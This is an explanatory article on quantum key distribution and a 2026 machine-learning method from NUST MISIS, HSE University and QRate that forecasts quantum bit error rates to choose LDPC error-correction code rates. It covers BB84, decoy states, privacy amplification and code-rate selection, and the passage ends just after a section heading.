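# Machine learning to predict error rates in quantum key distribution: the work of NUST MISIS, HSE University and QRate

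## What is quantum key distribution, and why do its keys contain errors?

In February 2026, the Moscow universities NUST MISIS and HSE University and the Russian company QRate announced a machine learning algorithm that tunes error correction in quantum key distribution, according to www1.ru's *New Algorithm for Improving the Reliability of Quantum Communication* (2026).

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties create a shared secret key, a string of random bits, by sending quantum states of light. Eavesdropping on these states causes detectable errors. The parties use the quantum link only to create the key, which they then use to encrypt ordinary traffic. The sender is conventionally called Alice, the receiver Bob and the eavesdropper Eve.

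In *Security of the decoy state method for quantum key distribution*, Trushechkin, Kiktenko and colleagues (2021) describe the known weaknesses of older ways of sharing a key. Couriers can be careless or corrupt. Public-key methods such as RSA depend on the difficulty of problems like factoring large numbers, which a large enough quantum computer could solve efficiently, and nobody has proved that an ordinary computer could not. The security of QKD depends on physics instead, but Alice and Bob still need an ordinary communication line besides the quantum one, and a short shared secret to begin with. In *Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes*, a detailed account of QRate's equipment, Makarov, Abrikosov and colleagues (2023) therefore regard the process as growing a key rather than making one from nothing.

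### One key through BB84

QRate's system runs BB84, the oldest QKD protocol and still the most widely studied. In *Quantum cryptography*, a reissue of their 1984 conference paper, Bennett and Brassard (2020) encode each bit in the polarization of a single photon, the direction in which its light wave oscillates. They use two encodings, called bases. In the rectilinear basis, horizontal polarization (0°) stands for 0 and vertical (90°) for 1. In the diagonal basis, 45° stands for 0 and 135° for 1.

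A photon polarized at angle α passes a filter set at angle β with probability cos²(α − β). It always passes if the angles are equal, passes half the time if they differ by 45°, and never passes if they differ by 90°. Measuring a diagonally polarized photon in the rectilinear basis therefore gives a random result and erases the bit the photon carried.

For each pulse Alice picks a random bit and a random basis. Bob, who knows neither, picks a basis of his own at random and measures. Afterwards he announces publicly which pulses he detected and which bases he used, but not his results, and Alice replies with the positions where her basis was the same. They throw away the rest. This step is sifting, and the bits that survive it form the sifted key. Here is an invented run of eight pulses:

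| Pulse | Alice's bit | Alice's basis | Photon | Bob's basis | Bob's result | After sifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rectilinear | 90° | rectilinear | 1 | keep |
| 2 | 0 | diagonal | 45° | rectilinear | 1 | discard |
| 3 | 0 | diagonal | 45° | diagonal | 0 | keep |
| 4 | 1 | rectilinear | 90° | diagonal | 1 | discard |
| 5 | 1 | diagonal | 135° | diagonal | 0 | keep (error) |
| 6 | 0 | rectilinear | 0° | rectilinear | 0 | keep |
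| 7 | 0 | rectilinear | 0° | diagonal | no click | discard |
| 8 | 1 | diagonal | 135° | rectilinear | 0 | discard |

Alice's sifted key is 1010 and Bob's is 1000. They also discard pulse 4 because their bases differed, even though Bob got the right bit by chance. In pulse 5 the bases matched, so their bits should have agreed, but they did not.

The quantum bit error rate, or QBER, is the share of sifted key bits in which Alice's and Bob's copies differ. It is 25% in this example and a few percent in working links. Working links also lose far more pulses than the one in eight lost here. In *Practical Decoy State for Quantum Key Distribution*, Ma, Qi and colleagues give one in a thousand as a typical chance that a photon survives the fiber and triggers Bob's detector. QRate's transmitter compensates by emitting 312.5 million pulses a second, and Bob starts the sifting exchange whenever he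 has collected about 1,900 clicks.

### Errors from an eavesdropper, and errors without one

Quantum mechanics prevents Eve from copying a photon in an unknown state, but she can measure each photon and send Bob a replacement. Since she does not know Alice's basis, she guesses wrongly half the time, and a photon re-sent in the wrong basis gives Bob a random bit, which is wrong half the time. Intercepting every photon therefore causes errors in a quarter of the sifted key. Bennett and Brassard state that cleverer measurements do no better, because any measurement expected to give Eve b bits of information about a photon's key bit (where b is at most 1/2) causes a disagreement between Alice and Bob with probability at least b/2.

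An eavesdropper does not have to intercept every photon. Measuring one in ten would add only 2.5 percentage points to the quantum bit error rate (QBER), and a link with no eavesdropper can easily have an error rate that high.

One ordinary cause is optical misalignment. Alice's and Bob's optics never line up perfectly, so a few photons land in the wrong detector even when nothing else goes wrong. Another is the dark count, a click from a detector that no photon has reached. Stray light has the same effect. Such clicks have nothing to do with Alice's bit, so half of them give the wrong value. Nath, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Practical QKD Post-Processing Algorithms Using a GUI-Based Simulation Framework*, combine these causes with the loss of photons in a formula that, in simplified notation, reads

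QBER = (e × S + B/2) / (S + B)

where e is the misalignment error, B is the probability of a background click, and S is the probability that a pulse's own light produces a click. S equals 1 − exp(−ημ), with μ the average number of photons per pulse and η the fraction of photons that get through the fiber and register.

The QBER rises with distance because S shrinks as the fiber gets longer while B stays the same. Ma and colleagues list values from one fiber experiment: a misalignment error of 3.3%, 1.7 background clicks per million pulses, a loss of 0.21 decibels per kilometer and a receiver efficiency of 4.5%. With an average of 0.48 photons per pulse, the formula gives a QBER of 3.3% at 50 km, 3.8% at 100 km and 8.0% at 150 km. Misalignment causes nearly all the errors at 50 km, while background clicks cause most of them at 150 km. In the experiment described in *Quantum key distribution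 over 122 km of standard telecom fiber*, stray light, part of it from the system's own clock laser, contributed more to the background than the detectors' dark counts did.

The formula treats e as a constant, which is reasonable for a link at one moment but not over a day. Optical fiber rotates the polarization of light, and the amount of rotation drifts. By the cosine rule above, a 10° rotation would send sin² 10°, or 3%, of photons to the wrong detector, and a 20° rotation would send nearly 12%. QRate's receiver has a polarization controller to undo the rotation, and in *Polarization drift compensation using supervised and reinforcement learning*, Kupriyanov, Kagramanyan and Rudavin calculate the correction from how the QBER changes under small trial rotations. The problem is worst for systems that, like QRate's, encode bits in polarization. In the 122 km experiment, which read its signals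 through interference, drift mostly caused bits to be lost and barely changed the QBER as long as the signal stayed well above the background.

A QKD system alternates between sending key and recalibrating, and its settings can also drift between calibrations. In *From Provable to Practical*, a survey of practical QKD security, Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali (2026) list this drift among the differences between deployed systems and the ideal devices assumed in security proofs.

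The QBER can also change abruptly. In *Asymmetric Adaptive LDPC-Based Information Reconciliation for Industrial Quantum Key Distribution*, Borisov, Petrov and Tayduganov (2022) report that the QBER rose from 2% to 8% during a burst on QRate devices, over a channel that passed 1% of the light.

### The 11% threshold

Alice and Bob cannot tell from an error what caused it. To be safe, they assume that Eve may have gained as much information as the observed errors would allow. They shorten the key accordingly, and if the error rate is high enough, no key is left.

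Shor and Preskill, in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*, located that point. In the limit of a very long key, the fraction of the sifted bits that can become secret key is

1 − 2h(Q)

where Q is the QBER and h(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q) is the binary entropy. This last quantity is the smallest amount of information per bit, on average, that tells Bob where his errors are. It appears twice because the key pays twice. One h(Q) covers what Alice and Bob must reveal in public to correct the errors. The other covers what Eve may have learned from the photons, which the proof bounds through a second kind of error (a phase error) that her measurements would cause.

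The formula leaves 72% of the sifted bits at a QBER of 2%, 43% at 5%, 20% at 8% and none at 11%. Real systems keep less. The 122 km experiment turned about half of its sifted bits into key at a QBER of 3.3%, where the formula gives 58%, and 4.6% of them at 8.9%, where it gives 13%.

The 11% figure depends on both the protocol and the security proof. *Proof of unconditional security of six-state quantum key distribution scheme* notes that an earlier proof for BB84 tolerated only about 7%. Nath and colleagues give 11% as the limit for ideal BB84 in which the correcting information flows one way. QRate's software computes how long the secret key may be and discards the block of key if the answer is zero or less, rather than applying a fixed cut-off.

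### Weak pulses and decoys

Shor and Preskill also assumed a perfect source of single photons. Producing single photons on demand and at high speed is difficult, so practical systems use an ordinary laser, dimmed until its pulses contain less than one photon on average. The number of photons in each pulse varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution. At an average of 0.48 photons per pulse, about 62% of pulses are empty, 30% contain one photon and 8% contain two or more.

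Eve can exploit the pulses with more than one photon. In a photon-number-splitting attack, she counts the photons in each pulse without disturbing their polarization, keeps one from each multi-photon pulse, and sends the rest on to Bob. She blocks as many single-photon pulses as she can without Bob noticing, which may be many because he expects to lose most pulses anyway. After Alice announces her bases, Eve measures each stored photon in the correct basis. She can learn much or all of the key this way without adding errors, so Alice and Bob can't detect the attack from the QBER.

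The remedy is for Alice to vary the brightness of her pulses. Signal pulses carry the key, and decoy pulses of other intensities are used only to measure the channel. Alice chooses each pulse's intensity at random and reveals it after Bob has made his measurements. Eve can count photons, but she can't tell a single photon in a decoy from one in a signal pulse, so she has to treat them alike. When signal pulses average 0.48 photons, more than one in five of those that contain any light have a spare photon. For decoys averaging 0.1 photons, the share is about one in twenty. If Eve blocks the single photons, she therefore removes almost all the decoys that contain light, and Bob's detection rates reveal the loss.

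QRate uses two decoy intensities. The vacuum decoy contains almost no light, so its clicks measure the background. The weak decoy's clicks come mostly from single photons and background. Alice and Bob combine the detection rates to get a lower limit on how many of their key bits came from single photons, and from this an upper limit on the error rate among those bits.

The decoys also let Bob count errors directly, because their bits never enter the key and Alice can reveal them. The equipment records an error rate and a detection probability for each of the three intensities. Nigmatullin, Borisov and colleagues (2024) use these six series of telemetry to make their forecasts in *An approach to quantum channel state estimation based on machine learning models*.

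### From sifted key to secret key

Everything after transmission is ordinary computing over a public line. In QRate's system, as Makarov and colleagues describe it, the work goes as follows.

1. Sifting. Alice and Bob keep the signal pulses for which their bases matched and gather the bits into blocks of 1.36 million.
2. Error correction. Alice's copy serves as the reference, and Bob finds his errors from parity checks defined by a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. They split each block into 50 pieces of 27,200 bits, correct each one separately and drop any piece that fails.
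3. Verification. A correction can appear to succeed and still leave the wrong bits, so the two sides compare 50-bit fingerprints (hash tags) of their keys. If the tags differ, they compare piece by piece and throw out the bad ones.
4. Parameter estimation. Bob knows which bits he had to flip, so he can now compute the QBER exactly. With the decoy statistics it gives him a limit on what Eve could know, and from that the permitted length of the final key.
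5. Privacy amplification. Both sides multiply the verified key by the same large random table of zeros and ones (a Toeplitz matrix), which compresses it into a shorter key about which Eve knows next to nothing.
6. Authentication. Eve may read the public messages but must not be able to alter or forge them, so a tag computed with a secret key protects every message. After the first round that secret comes out of the key the system has already made.

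This order differs slightly from the textbook protocol of Bennett and Brassard, in which Alice and Bob first estimate the errors by publicly comparing a random sample of perhaps a third of their bits, which they must then discard. QRate's order saves those bits, but it leaves the exact error rate of a piece of key unknown when its correction begins.

How far privacy amplification shortens the key depends on a formula that Makarov and colleagues give:

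final length = m × [1 − h(E)] − leak − 200

Here m is the lower limit on the number of verified bits that came from single photons, E is the upper limit on their error rate, and "leak" is the number of bits of information that the parties disclosed during correction and verification, each of which shortens the key by one bit. The 200 is a rounded safety margin that keeps the chance of failure in this step to one in a trillion. Bits from pulses with several photons don't count towards m, because Eve may know them completely. Suppose that a full block of 1.36 million bits passes verification, that at least 816,000 of them came from single photons with an error rate of at most 3%, and that correction leaked 230,000 bits. The first term is then about 657,000, and the final key is about 427,000 bits long, under a third of the block.

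Authentication then uses some of the key. For an earlier Russian design, Kiktenko, Trushechkin and colleagues (2016) put this at no more than 15% of the key produced, in *Post-processing procedure for industrial quantum key distribution systems*.

Error correction usually takes the most computation of these steps. Borisov and colleagues call it the most complex and time-consuming part of the procedure, and the one that uses up the most key. Sifting compares lists and hashing takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, but correcting errors with an LDPC code requires a search. The decoder repeatedly revises its estimate of every bit using the parity checks, until all the checks are satisfied or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, which Kiktenko and colleagues set at about 60. New key keeps arriving during this work, and in fast systems the processing has to keep up almost in real time, according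 to NUST MISIS's *The Key to Security*.

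## What was announced in February 2026?

NUST MISIS announced the work in a press release headlined "Scientists Strengthen Quantum Cryptography with a Neural Network", and www1.ru reported it on 6 February 2026.

According to NUST MISIS, the algorithm uses telemetry, the running record of the system's own measurements, to forecast the QBER of key that Bob has received but not yet corrected. The system then uses the forecast to choose an error-correcting code. A code that suits the actual error rate works fast and reveals little about the key. The forecast does not reduce noise on the link, because the errors are already in Bob's copy when the algorithm runs.

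The model uses telemetry from the decoy pulses as well as the past error rates of the signal pulses. If the fiber or one of Bob's detectors suddenly changes, this telemetry can show the change before the next correction starts. According to NUST MISIS, these extra inputs let the model adapt quickly to unexpected changes.

### What the scientists and the rector said

Andrey Tayduganov, who heads the Laboratory of Quantum Communications Theory at NUST MISIS, explained that Alice and Bob divide their keys into small blocks and exchange a syndrome, a list of parity-check results, for each one. He said the process becomes slower and "more vulnerable" the more of this information a block needs, so the algorithm "selects the optimal error correction mode for each block".

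By "block", Tayduganov means the piece of key that one use of the code corrects. Specialists usually call this a frame, and QRate's larger blocks each contain 50 frames. "Vulnerable" is imprecise because disclosing more makes the final key shorter, not less secret.

Denis Derkach, who heads the laboratory for big data analysis methods at HSE University, said the method's main advantage is that the team validated it on real experimental data. He said most approaches in the literature have been tested only in simulations, where high performance is easier to reach. The slides by Nigmatullin and colleagues support the first claim well, since they compare eight forecasting methods on recorded data and then describe tests on real transmitters. Derkach also called the method "directly applicable to specific physical setups". That is a strength for QRate, although a model fitted to particular equipment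 may need new training data before it works elsewhere.

The rector of NUST MISIS, Alevtina Chernikova, called the algorithm "an important step toward building scalable and practical quantum networks" and described it as part of "Quantum Internet", a strategic project that a team under Professor Alexey Ustinov carries out at the university. One of the project's goals is to turn laboratory quantum technologies into products that Russia can export. The funding comes from Priority 2030, a program of Russia's Ministry of Science and Higher Education (project number K1-2022-027), but NUST MISIS does not give the amount.

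The forecasting algorithm has a fairly distant connection to a quantum internet. NUST MISIS's *Russian Quantum Network Node for the Internet of the Future Created* uses the term for technologies that would connect remote quantum computers to a common network, and mentions prototypes of quantum processors and microwave interfaces. The algorithm is ordinary software that helps two parties on a single link process their key, and neither needs a quantum computer.

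NUST MISIS gives no performance figures for the algorithm, such as its forecasting error, the gain in key or a comparison with the method it would replace. It also does not say whether QRate has put the algorithm into its products. The 2024 slides give figures for two tests on real equipment. One showed a small but statistically significant gain in correction efficiency, and the other showed no significant gain.

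Nigmatullin and colleagues also warn in the slides that the model can do worse in some conditions, partly because most of their data came from stable periods. This is hard to reconcile with quick adaptation to unexpected changes. The team may have solved the problem later, since the published paper came out more than a year after the talk.

### From a student project to a journal

The announcement publicized work that the team had already presented and published. The work goes back at least to a student project at MIEM HSE, the university's institute of electronics and mathematics, that began on 10 March 2023. Derkach proposed and led the project, and Roman Nigmatullin, then a student, was the developer.

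The algorithm already had the aim that NUST MISIS announced three years later. It was meant to predict the QBER of the current frame as accurately as possible before correction, promptly detect abrupt jumps, and adapt the code's parameters to changing conditions. The planned inputs were the QBER of earlier frames, the QBER of the decoys and a theoretical model. The 2024 slides omit the theoretical model and list only measured quantities.

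The project page describes the task as improving an existing implementation, which it does not identify. It was probably QRate's, because Nikolay Borisov and Tayduganov, who later co-authored work with Nigmatullin and Derkach, had published an adaptive error correction scheme for QRate devices in 2022.

Research code from this work also appears to be public. *QBER Forecasting*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub by a user called rmnigm, describes models for predicting the QBER from real experimental data. The page does not give the user's real name, but the handle matches the beginning of Nigmatullin's student e-mail address. The user also mentions a second repository, which contains prototype services built with Apache Thrift, a tool for connecting programs. The team used Thrift services in its tests on transmitters.

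The software catalog Ecosyste.ms lists CatBoost, a gradient boosting library, and PyTorch Lightning, a neural network library, among the packages that *rmnigm / qber-forecasting* needs, so the developer was trying both approaches. The creation date, about 2023, fits the start of the student project.

Nigmatullin presented the results in a 15-minute talk in Yerevan on 22 October 2024. The conference record of Nigmatullin and colleagues lists the talk at 14:45. *Methods of quantum computing and quantum information processing* (2024), the afternoon session's program from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international physics center in Russia, lists the venue as Yerevan State University.

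JINR also publishes the journal in which the paper appeared, and this is why work on cryptography was published alongside papers on particle tracking and neutron stars. JINR's *Review of Particles & Nuclei journal, #6 (Vol. 56) 2025* (2025), a notice of 28 November 2025, presents the issue as the materials of the Yerevan conference, which covered computational physics in general. NUST MISIS cites the journal by the title of its English edition, *Physics of Particles and Nuclei*. The press release came about ten weeks after JINR's notice and more than 15 months after the talk.

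The paper has seven authors, the same seven as the talk. Nigmatullin, Borisov and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine-Learning Approach to Quantum State Estimation*, give their affiliations as follows:

| Author | HSE University | NUST MISIS | QRate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Nigmatullin | yes | | |
| Nikolay Borisov | | yes | yes |
| Bella Meretukova | | yes | yes |
| David Kagramanyan | yes | | |
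| Andrey Tayduganov | | yes | yes |
| Artem Ryzhikov | yes | | |
| Denis Derkach | yes | | |

The four HSE authors belong to the university's Laboratory of Methods for Big Data Analysis, and the other three to the Laboratory of Quantum Information Technologies at NUST MISIS. Ustinov, who leads the wider project, is not an author.

QRate's technical director, Igor Pavlov, states in *Пользовательские приложения для сетей КРК* ("User applications for QKD networks") that the company was founded in 2015 and develops and makes security equipment based on QKD. All three NUST MISIS authors therefore also have a tie to a company that could sell the result. In the release, NUST MISIS names QRate as a partner but introduces Tayduganov only by the university post. The tie is also useful, because a machine learning group needs records from working devices, and QRate makes such devices.

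### Neural networks, block sizes and quantum states

The headline of the NUST MISIS press release misleadingly refers to a neural network, while the body mentions only machine learning. The team did test neural networks (three kinds, according to the slides), but its best model on recorded data was gradient-boosted exponential smoothing. This method starts from a running average of past error rates and corrects it with many small decision trees.

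In their abstract, Nigmatullin and colleagues present the result as evidence for "lightweight and interpretable" models over complex neural ones, and in the Russian version they call the lighter methods classical. The models the team later tested on transmitters also used decision trees. Taken at face value, the headline is roughly the opposite of the paper's finding. The www1.ru report is more accurate on this point because it refers to lightweight machine learning systems.

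The www1.ru report is less accurate about what the system adjusts. It says in one passage that the algorithm chooses the best correction algorithm, and in another that it chooses the best size for the blocks of key, because smaller blocks slow down verification and make the process more vulnerable. NUST MISIS doesn't mention choosing a block size. Tayduganov was talking about how much extra information the parties exchange for each block, and a journalist may have changed this to the size of the block. www1.ru cites the news agency TASS as its source, so the change may have been made before the story reached the site.

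According to the abstract, the quantity to optimize is the code rate, which is one minus the ratio of the syndrome's length to the code's length. The code rate can change while the frame stays the same size. For QRate's frames of 27,200 bits, a syndrome of 5,440 bits would give a code rate of 0.8, and one of 8,160 bits would give 0.7. At the lower rate, Bob can correct more errors, but Alice discloses 2,720 more bits. A forecast of the error rate helps the system choose between such rates.

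The www1.ru report also describes key distribution as something that happens in quantum computers, which QRate's system does not contain.

The paper's title also causes confusion, because "state estimation" in quantum physics normally means working out an unknown quantum state from measurements. *Machine learning for enhancing quantum state estimation* (Glasser, Lohani and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses neural networks to reconstruct density matrices, the tables of numbers from which a physicist can calculate the probability of any measurement result. Nigmatullin and colleagues' model produces only one number, the expected error rate of the next piece of key.

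The title of the Yerevan talk was clearer because it referred to "quantum channel state estimation", while the printed title omits the word "channel". The state of a channel is its condition, and the error rate is a reasonable measure of it. The subject codes under the abstract do not help a searcher either, because in PACS, a classification of physics topics, 44.25.+f stands for natural convection and 44.90.+c for other topics in heat transfer.

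*Polarization Drift Compensation for Quantum Key Distribution Using Machine Learning* (Kupriyanov, Rudavin and colleagues, 2025), in the same issue, is also easy to mistake for this paper. It shares two authors with this one, Kagramanyan and Derkach, and some of its authors also work at QRate. It deals with controlling the light's polarization in the fiber to prevent errors, whereas Nigmatullin and colleagues try to predict how many errors there will be.

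### Which documents are public

The open record is uneven, and the only test results in it are in the slides.

| Document | Date | Freely available content | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student project page, MIEM HSE | from March 2023 | aims, planned inputs, participants | none |
| Code repository, rmnigm | from about 2023 | research code and a short statement of the problem | none in the description |
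| Conference slides, Nigmatullin and colleagues | October 2024 | all 12 slides | forecasting errors of eight models, two tests on transmitters |
| Journal abstract, Nigmatullin and colleagues | November 2025 | two pages, in English and Russian | "significant improvements", without figures |
| Press release, NUST MISIS | February 2026 | full text | none |

The contents page of the English edition, Physics of Particles and Nuclei (2025), lists a longer English version of the paper. This version starts on page 1548 and the next paper starts on page 1555, so it is at most seven pages long. The entry links to an abstract, and JINR's page for the issue also has only abstracts. The slides are brief and do not give the length of the tests or the number of frames in them. Anyone can read the code, but Ecosyste.ms lists no license for it, so other researchers have no general permission to reuse it.

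## Why does error correction need the error rate in advance?

Alice has to decide how much parity information to send before she or Bob knows how many errors his key contains. If she sends too little, Bob can't find all the errors. If she sends too much, she can't take it back, and the excess shortens the final key. The code rate sets the amount, and in their journal abstract Nigmatullin and colleagues call the QBER estimate pivotal for choosing that rate.

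### A parity-check table for seven bits

A parity check covers a fixed set of bits and gives 0 if the number of ones among them is even and 1 if it is odd. An LDPC code is a large table of such checks. The table below has three checks on seven bits, with a 1 wherever a check covers a bit. It also includes an invented key for each side.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
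| Check A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice's key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob's key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

1. Alice computes her parities. Check A covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7, which contain three ones, so it gives 1. Checks B and C each find two ones and give 0. Her syndrome is 100, and she sends it to Bob over the public line.
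2. Bob does the same with his own key and gets 111.
3. He compares the two. Check A agrees, while B and C differ. Bit 6 is the only one that B and C both cover and A does not, so he flips it, and his key now matches Alice's.

If H is the table written as a matrix, and x_A and x_B are Alice's and Bob's keys, then Alice's syndrome is s_A = H x_A and Bob's is s_B = H x_B. Every sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 2. Bob looks for an error pattern e, a string with a 1 at each wrong bit, that satisfies H e = s_A + s_B.

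Eve can also read the syndrome, which narrows Alice's key from 128 possible strings to 16. This gives Eve three bits of information, which privacy amplification must later remove. The code rate R is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

This code can repair only one error. Suppose bits 3 and 6 are both wrong. Bob's syndrome then differs from Alice's in checks A and C, as it would if only bit 5 were wrong. He flips bit 5 and now has three errors, even though all his checks match hers. Large codes can fail in the same way, which is why Alice and Bob compare hash tags afterwards.

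The seven-bit table is a Hamming code. Nath and colleagues describe its use in Winnow, an older correction protocol that splits the key into short blocks and looks for one error in each. An LDPC code may have thousands of checks on tens of thousands of bits, but each check covers only a few bits, so almost all of the table is zeros, which is why the code is called "low density".

### How Bob searches a large table

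Bob can't read the answer directly from a table of that size. Many error patterns fit any given pair of syndromes, and he wants the most likely one, which has the fewest errors. Elkouss, Martinez-Mateo and Martin (2010) point out in *Information Reconciliation for Quantum Key Distribution* that finding the best solution for a general code is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays practical as the code grows. The sparse table of an LDPC code allows a good shortcut called belief propagation.

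*Symmetric blind information reconciliation for quantum key distribution* (Kiktenko, Trushechkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure in detail. The decoder gives every key bit a starting confidence of ln((1 − q)/q), where q is the estimated QBER. This is 3.9 for an estimate of 2% and 3.5 for 3%. For each bit in each check, the decoder then works out which value the other bits in that check imply, and how strongly. It adds up the results from all the checks that cover the bit, updates its confidence in the bit, and repeats the process. If several checks contradict a bit, the confidence falls, and eventually the decoder flips the bit.

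Error correction uses the QBER estimate to choose the code and to set the decoder's initial confidence values. The choice of code matters more for the key because it determines how much information Alice reveals.

Borisov and colleagues use an approximation called min-sum, which needs less computation because the strength of a vote depends only on the least certain of the other bits. They also have Alice and Bob first shuffle the bits of each frame into the same new order, to spread bursts of errors over many checks.

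### The least that Alice can disclose

Three checks have eight possible outcomes, just enough to distinguish "no error" from seven single errors. The same counting gives the minimum syndrome length for a long key. A frame of 27,200 key bits with a QBER of 2% contains 544 errors, and there are roughly 2^3,847 ways to place them. A syndrome of m bits has 2^m possible values. If m is much smaller than 3,847, huge numbers of equally likely error patterns share each syndrome, and Bob cannot tell which one occurred.

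For each key bit, the sender needs to supply at least h(Q) bits of information, where Q is the QBER and h is the binary entropy function, which also sets the 11% threshold. This minimum is 0.141 bits at a QBER of 2% and 0.194 at 3%. Elkouss and colleagues trace it to a theorem by Slepian and Wolf about compressing data for a receiver who already holds a similar copy. The sender needs to supply only what the receiver can't work out from that copy.

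The correction efficiency compares the actual disclosure with this minimum:

f_EC = bits disclosed / (number of key bits × h(Q))

No decoder can reliably correct a long key with f_EC below 1, because Bob has not received all the information he needs. The name "efficiency" is a little awkward, since a larger value means less efficient correction.

In real systems, f_EC stays above 1 for two main reasons. First, the number of errors in a frame fluctuates. At an average of 544 errors, the standard deviation is about 23, and each additional error raises the minimum by about 5.6 bits, so a frame one standard deviation above average needs about 130 more bits, or 3%. Nath and colleagues add a term for this fluctuation when they choose the length of the first syndrome. Second, belief propagation is an imperfect search. As Kiktenko and colleagues note, an f_EC above 1 does not guarantee success, which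 also depends on the table and on how many rounds the decoder may run.

Kiktenko, Malyshev and colleagues (2018) write in *Error estimation at the information reconciliation stage of quantum key distribution* that 1.1 to 1.3 is usually enough. The 2024 slides by Nigmatullin and colleagues give 1.2 to 1.3 as the usual range.

Cascade, an older protocol, can bring f_EC closer to 1. Alice and Bob compare the parities of blocks of key. When two parities differ, they halve the block and compare again until they find the wrong bit. In *Performance of Cascade and LDPC-codes for Information Reconciliation*, Mueller, De Lazzari and colleagues (2024) ran Cascade and LDPC codes for about 27 hours on an Italian commercial system. Cascade averaged an f_EC of 1.036, compared with 1.166 for the LDPC codes. But Cascade needed 446 messages per frame on average, while the LDPC codes needed about three.

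Cascade also uses a QBER estimate to set the size of its first blocks, but it can recover from a poor one because each later parity request depends on the earlier replies. In simulations by Mueller and colleagues, its f_EC stayed below 1.1 as long as the estimate was within three percentage points of the true value. A bad estimate does more harm with an LDPC code, because most of the information is disclosed in the first message.

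### Choosing a code

For a target efficiency, the formula for f_EC can be turned round to give a code rate. Borisov and colleagues found by trial that a starting value of 1.15 worked best, so their 2022 scheme aims for

R = 1 − 1.15 × h(estimated QBER)

This gives 0.837 for an estimate of 2%, 0.776 for 3% and 0.671 for 5%.

Building a new table for every frame would take too much computing, so the scheme stores nine codes, with rates from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. None of them has a rate of 0.837. At a QBER of 2%, the unmodified code with rate 0.85 would give an f_EC of 1.06, which leaves very little margin. The next lower rate, 0.8, would give 1.41 and waste a good deal of key.

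To reach the rates in between, Alice and Bob add filler to the key. The code covers 32,000 positions, of which 27,200 hold key bits and 4,800 hold filler of two kinds:

- Shortened bits have values that both sides know, because identical pseudo-random generators produce them. They contain no errors, so the syndrome has fewer uncertain bits to deal with. Shortening lowers the effective code rate.
- Punctured bits have values that each side draws from its own true random generator. Bob knows nothing about Alice's, so the syndrome has more to resolve. Puncturing raises the effective code rate.

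Elkouss and colleagues illustrate this with a small code of eight bits and rate 1/2. Puncturing one bit raises the rate to 4/7, and shortening one lowers it to 3/7.

Punctured bits also reduce what the syndrome reveals to Eve about the key. If a check covers one of Alice's secret random bits, its parity looks random to everyone else and reveals nothing about the key. Kiktenko and colleagues show in their paper on symmetric reconciliation that the leak from the syndrome is therefore its length minus the number of punctured bits. They place the punctured bits so that no check covers more than one of them, as do Borisov and colleagues.

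For an estimate of 2%, the target disclosure is 1.15 × 0.1414 × 27,200, or 4,424 bits. Three of the nine codes can reach it with a suitable mix of filler:

| Stored code rate | Syndrome length | Punctured bits | Shortened bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4,800 | 376 | 4,424 |
| 0.80 | 6,400 | 1,976 | 2,824 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 3,576 | 1,224 |

In every row, the syndrome length minus the punctured bits is 4,424. The 0.9 code's syndrome is too short, at 3,200 bits, and the 0.7 code would need more punctured bits than there is filler. The scheme takes the remaining code with the highest rate, provided the estimated QBER is below that code's error threshold and its table has room for the punctured bits.

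The formula gives a code rate above 0.9 when the estimated error rate is under about 1.1%, and a code rate below 0.5 when the estimate is over about 9%. In the first case, the scheme uses the 0.9 code and punctures as many bits as that code allows. In the second, it uses the 0.5 code and shortens all the filler.

### Extra rounds when decoding fails

If the decoder doesn't find a solution, Bob reports the failure and Alice discloses more information. She starts with the values of her punctured bits, which help a lot because Bob knew nothing about them and each one makes a previously masked check usable. If she runs out, she discloses key bits chosen pseudo-randomly, which help less because Bob already has most of them right.

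The number of bits that Alice discloses in extra round k is

d = (f_k − f_now) × 32,000 × estimated QBER, with f_k = 1.15 + 0.03k

where f_now is the disclosure so far divided by the minimum for the estimated QBER. With an estimate of 2%, Alice reveals about 19 bits in the first extra round and 35 in the second, and the steps level off at around 115. Starting small avoids waste when the first attempt only just failed.

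The rounds end when decoding succeeds or the frame reaches its time or iteration limit. The time limit is measured in milliseconds and depends mainly on the quality of the public line. If Bob has not decoded the frame by then, both sides discard it. The share of frames discarded this way is the frame error rate (FER).

With extra rounds, Alice and Bob may not need an estimate at all. In blind reconciliation, they start from a high code rate and disclose more information until the decoder succeeds. *Optimization of Information Reconciliation for Decoy-State Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) applies a similar approach to satellite links. It uses "rateless" codes, whose rate falls step by step, and lists not needing an accurate estimate beforehand as an advantage.

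Blind reconciliation can correct errors without an advance estimate, but it takes longer. Kiktenko and colleagues say it needs up to about ten rounds of communication, compared with one for a code whose rate Alice and Bob set in advance. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) consider these repeated exchanges a serious problem on satellite links, where each message takes a long time. Their paper, *Key Reconciliation with RC-LDPC/Error Estimation for Satellite-based FSO/QKD Systems*, therefore adds an error estimate to blind reconciliation. Borisov and colleagues argue that the blind method is still rather sensitive to the code rate it starts from. Their scheme uses an estimate to choose a starting rate close to the right one and keeps the extra rounds as a fallback.

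Blind reconciliation also has a symmetric form, in which both sides run the decoder and exchange the bits whose values are least certain. In simulations by Kiktenko and colleagues, this improved efficiency by about 10% over the ordinary blind method and needed about 30% fewer requests. But it requires Alice to have a powerful computer too. Borisov and colleagues wanted a scheme for small, cheap transmitters, such as a card inside a personal computer, so in theirs only Bob decodes. Alice can't tell which bits are hard to decode, so it matters more that the first choice of code is good.

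### What a wrong estimate costs

The formulas above give the disclosure in the first round for any combination of true and estimated QBER:

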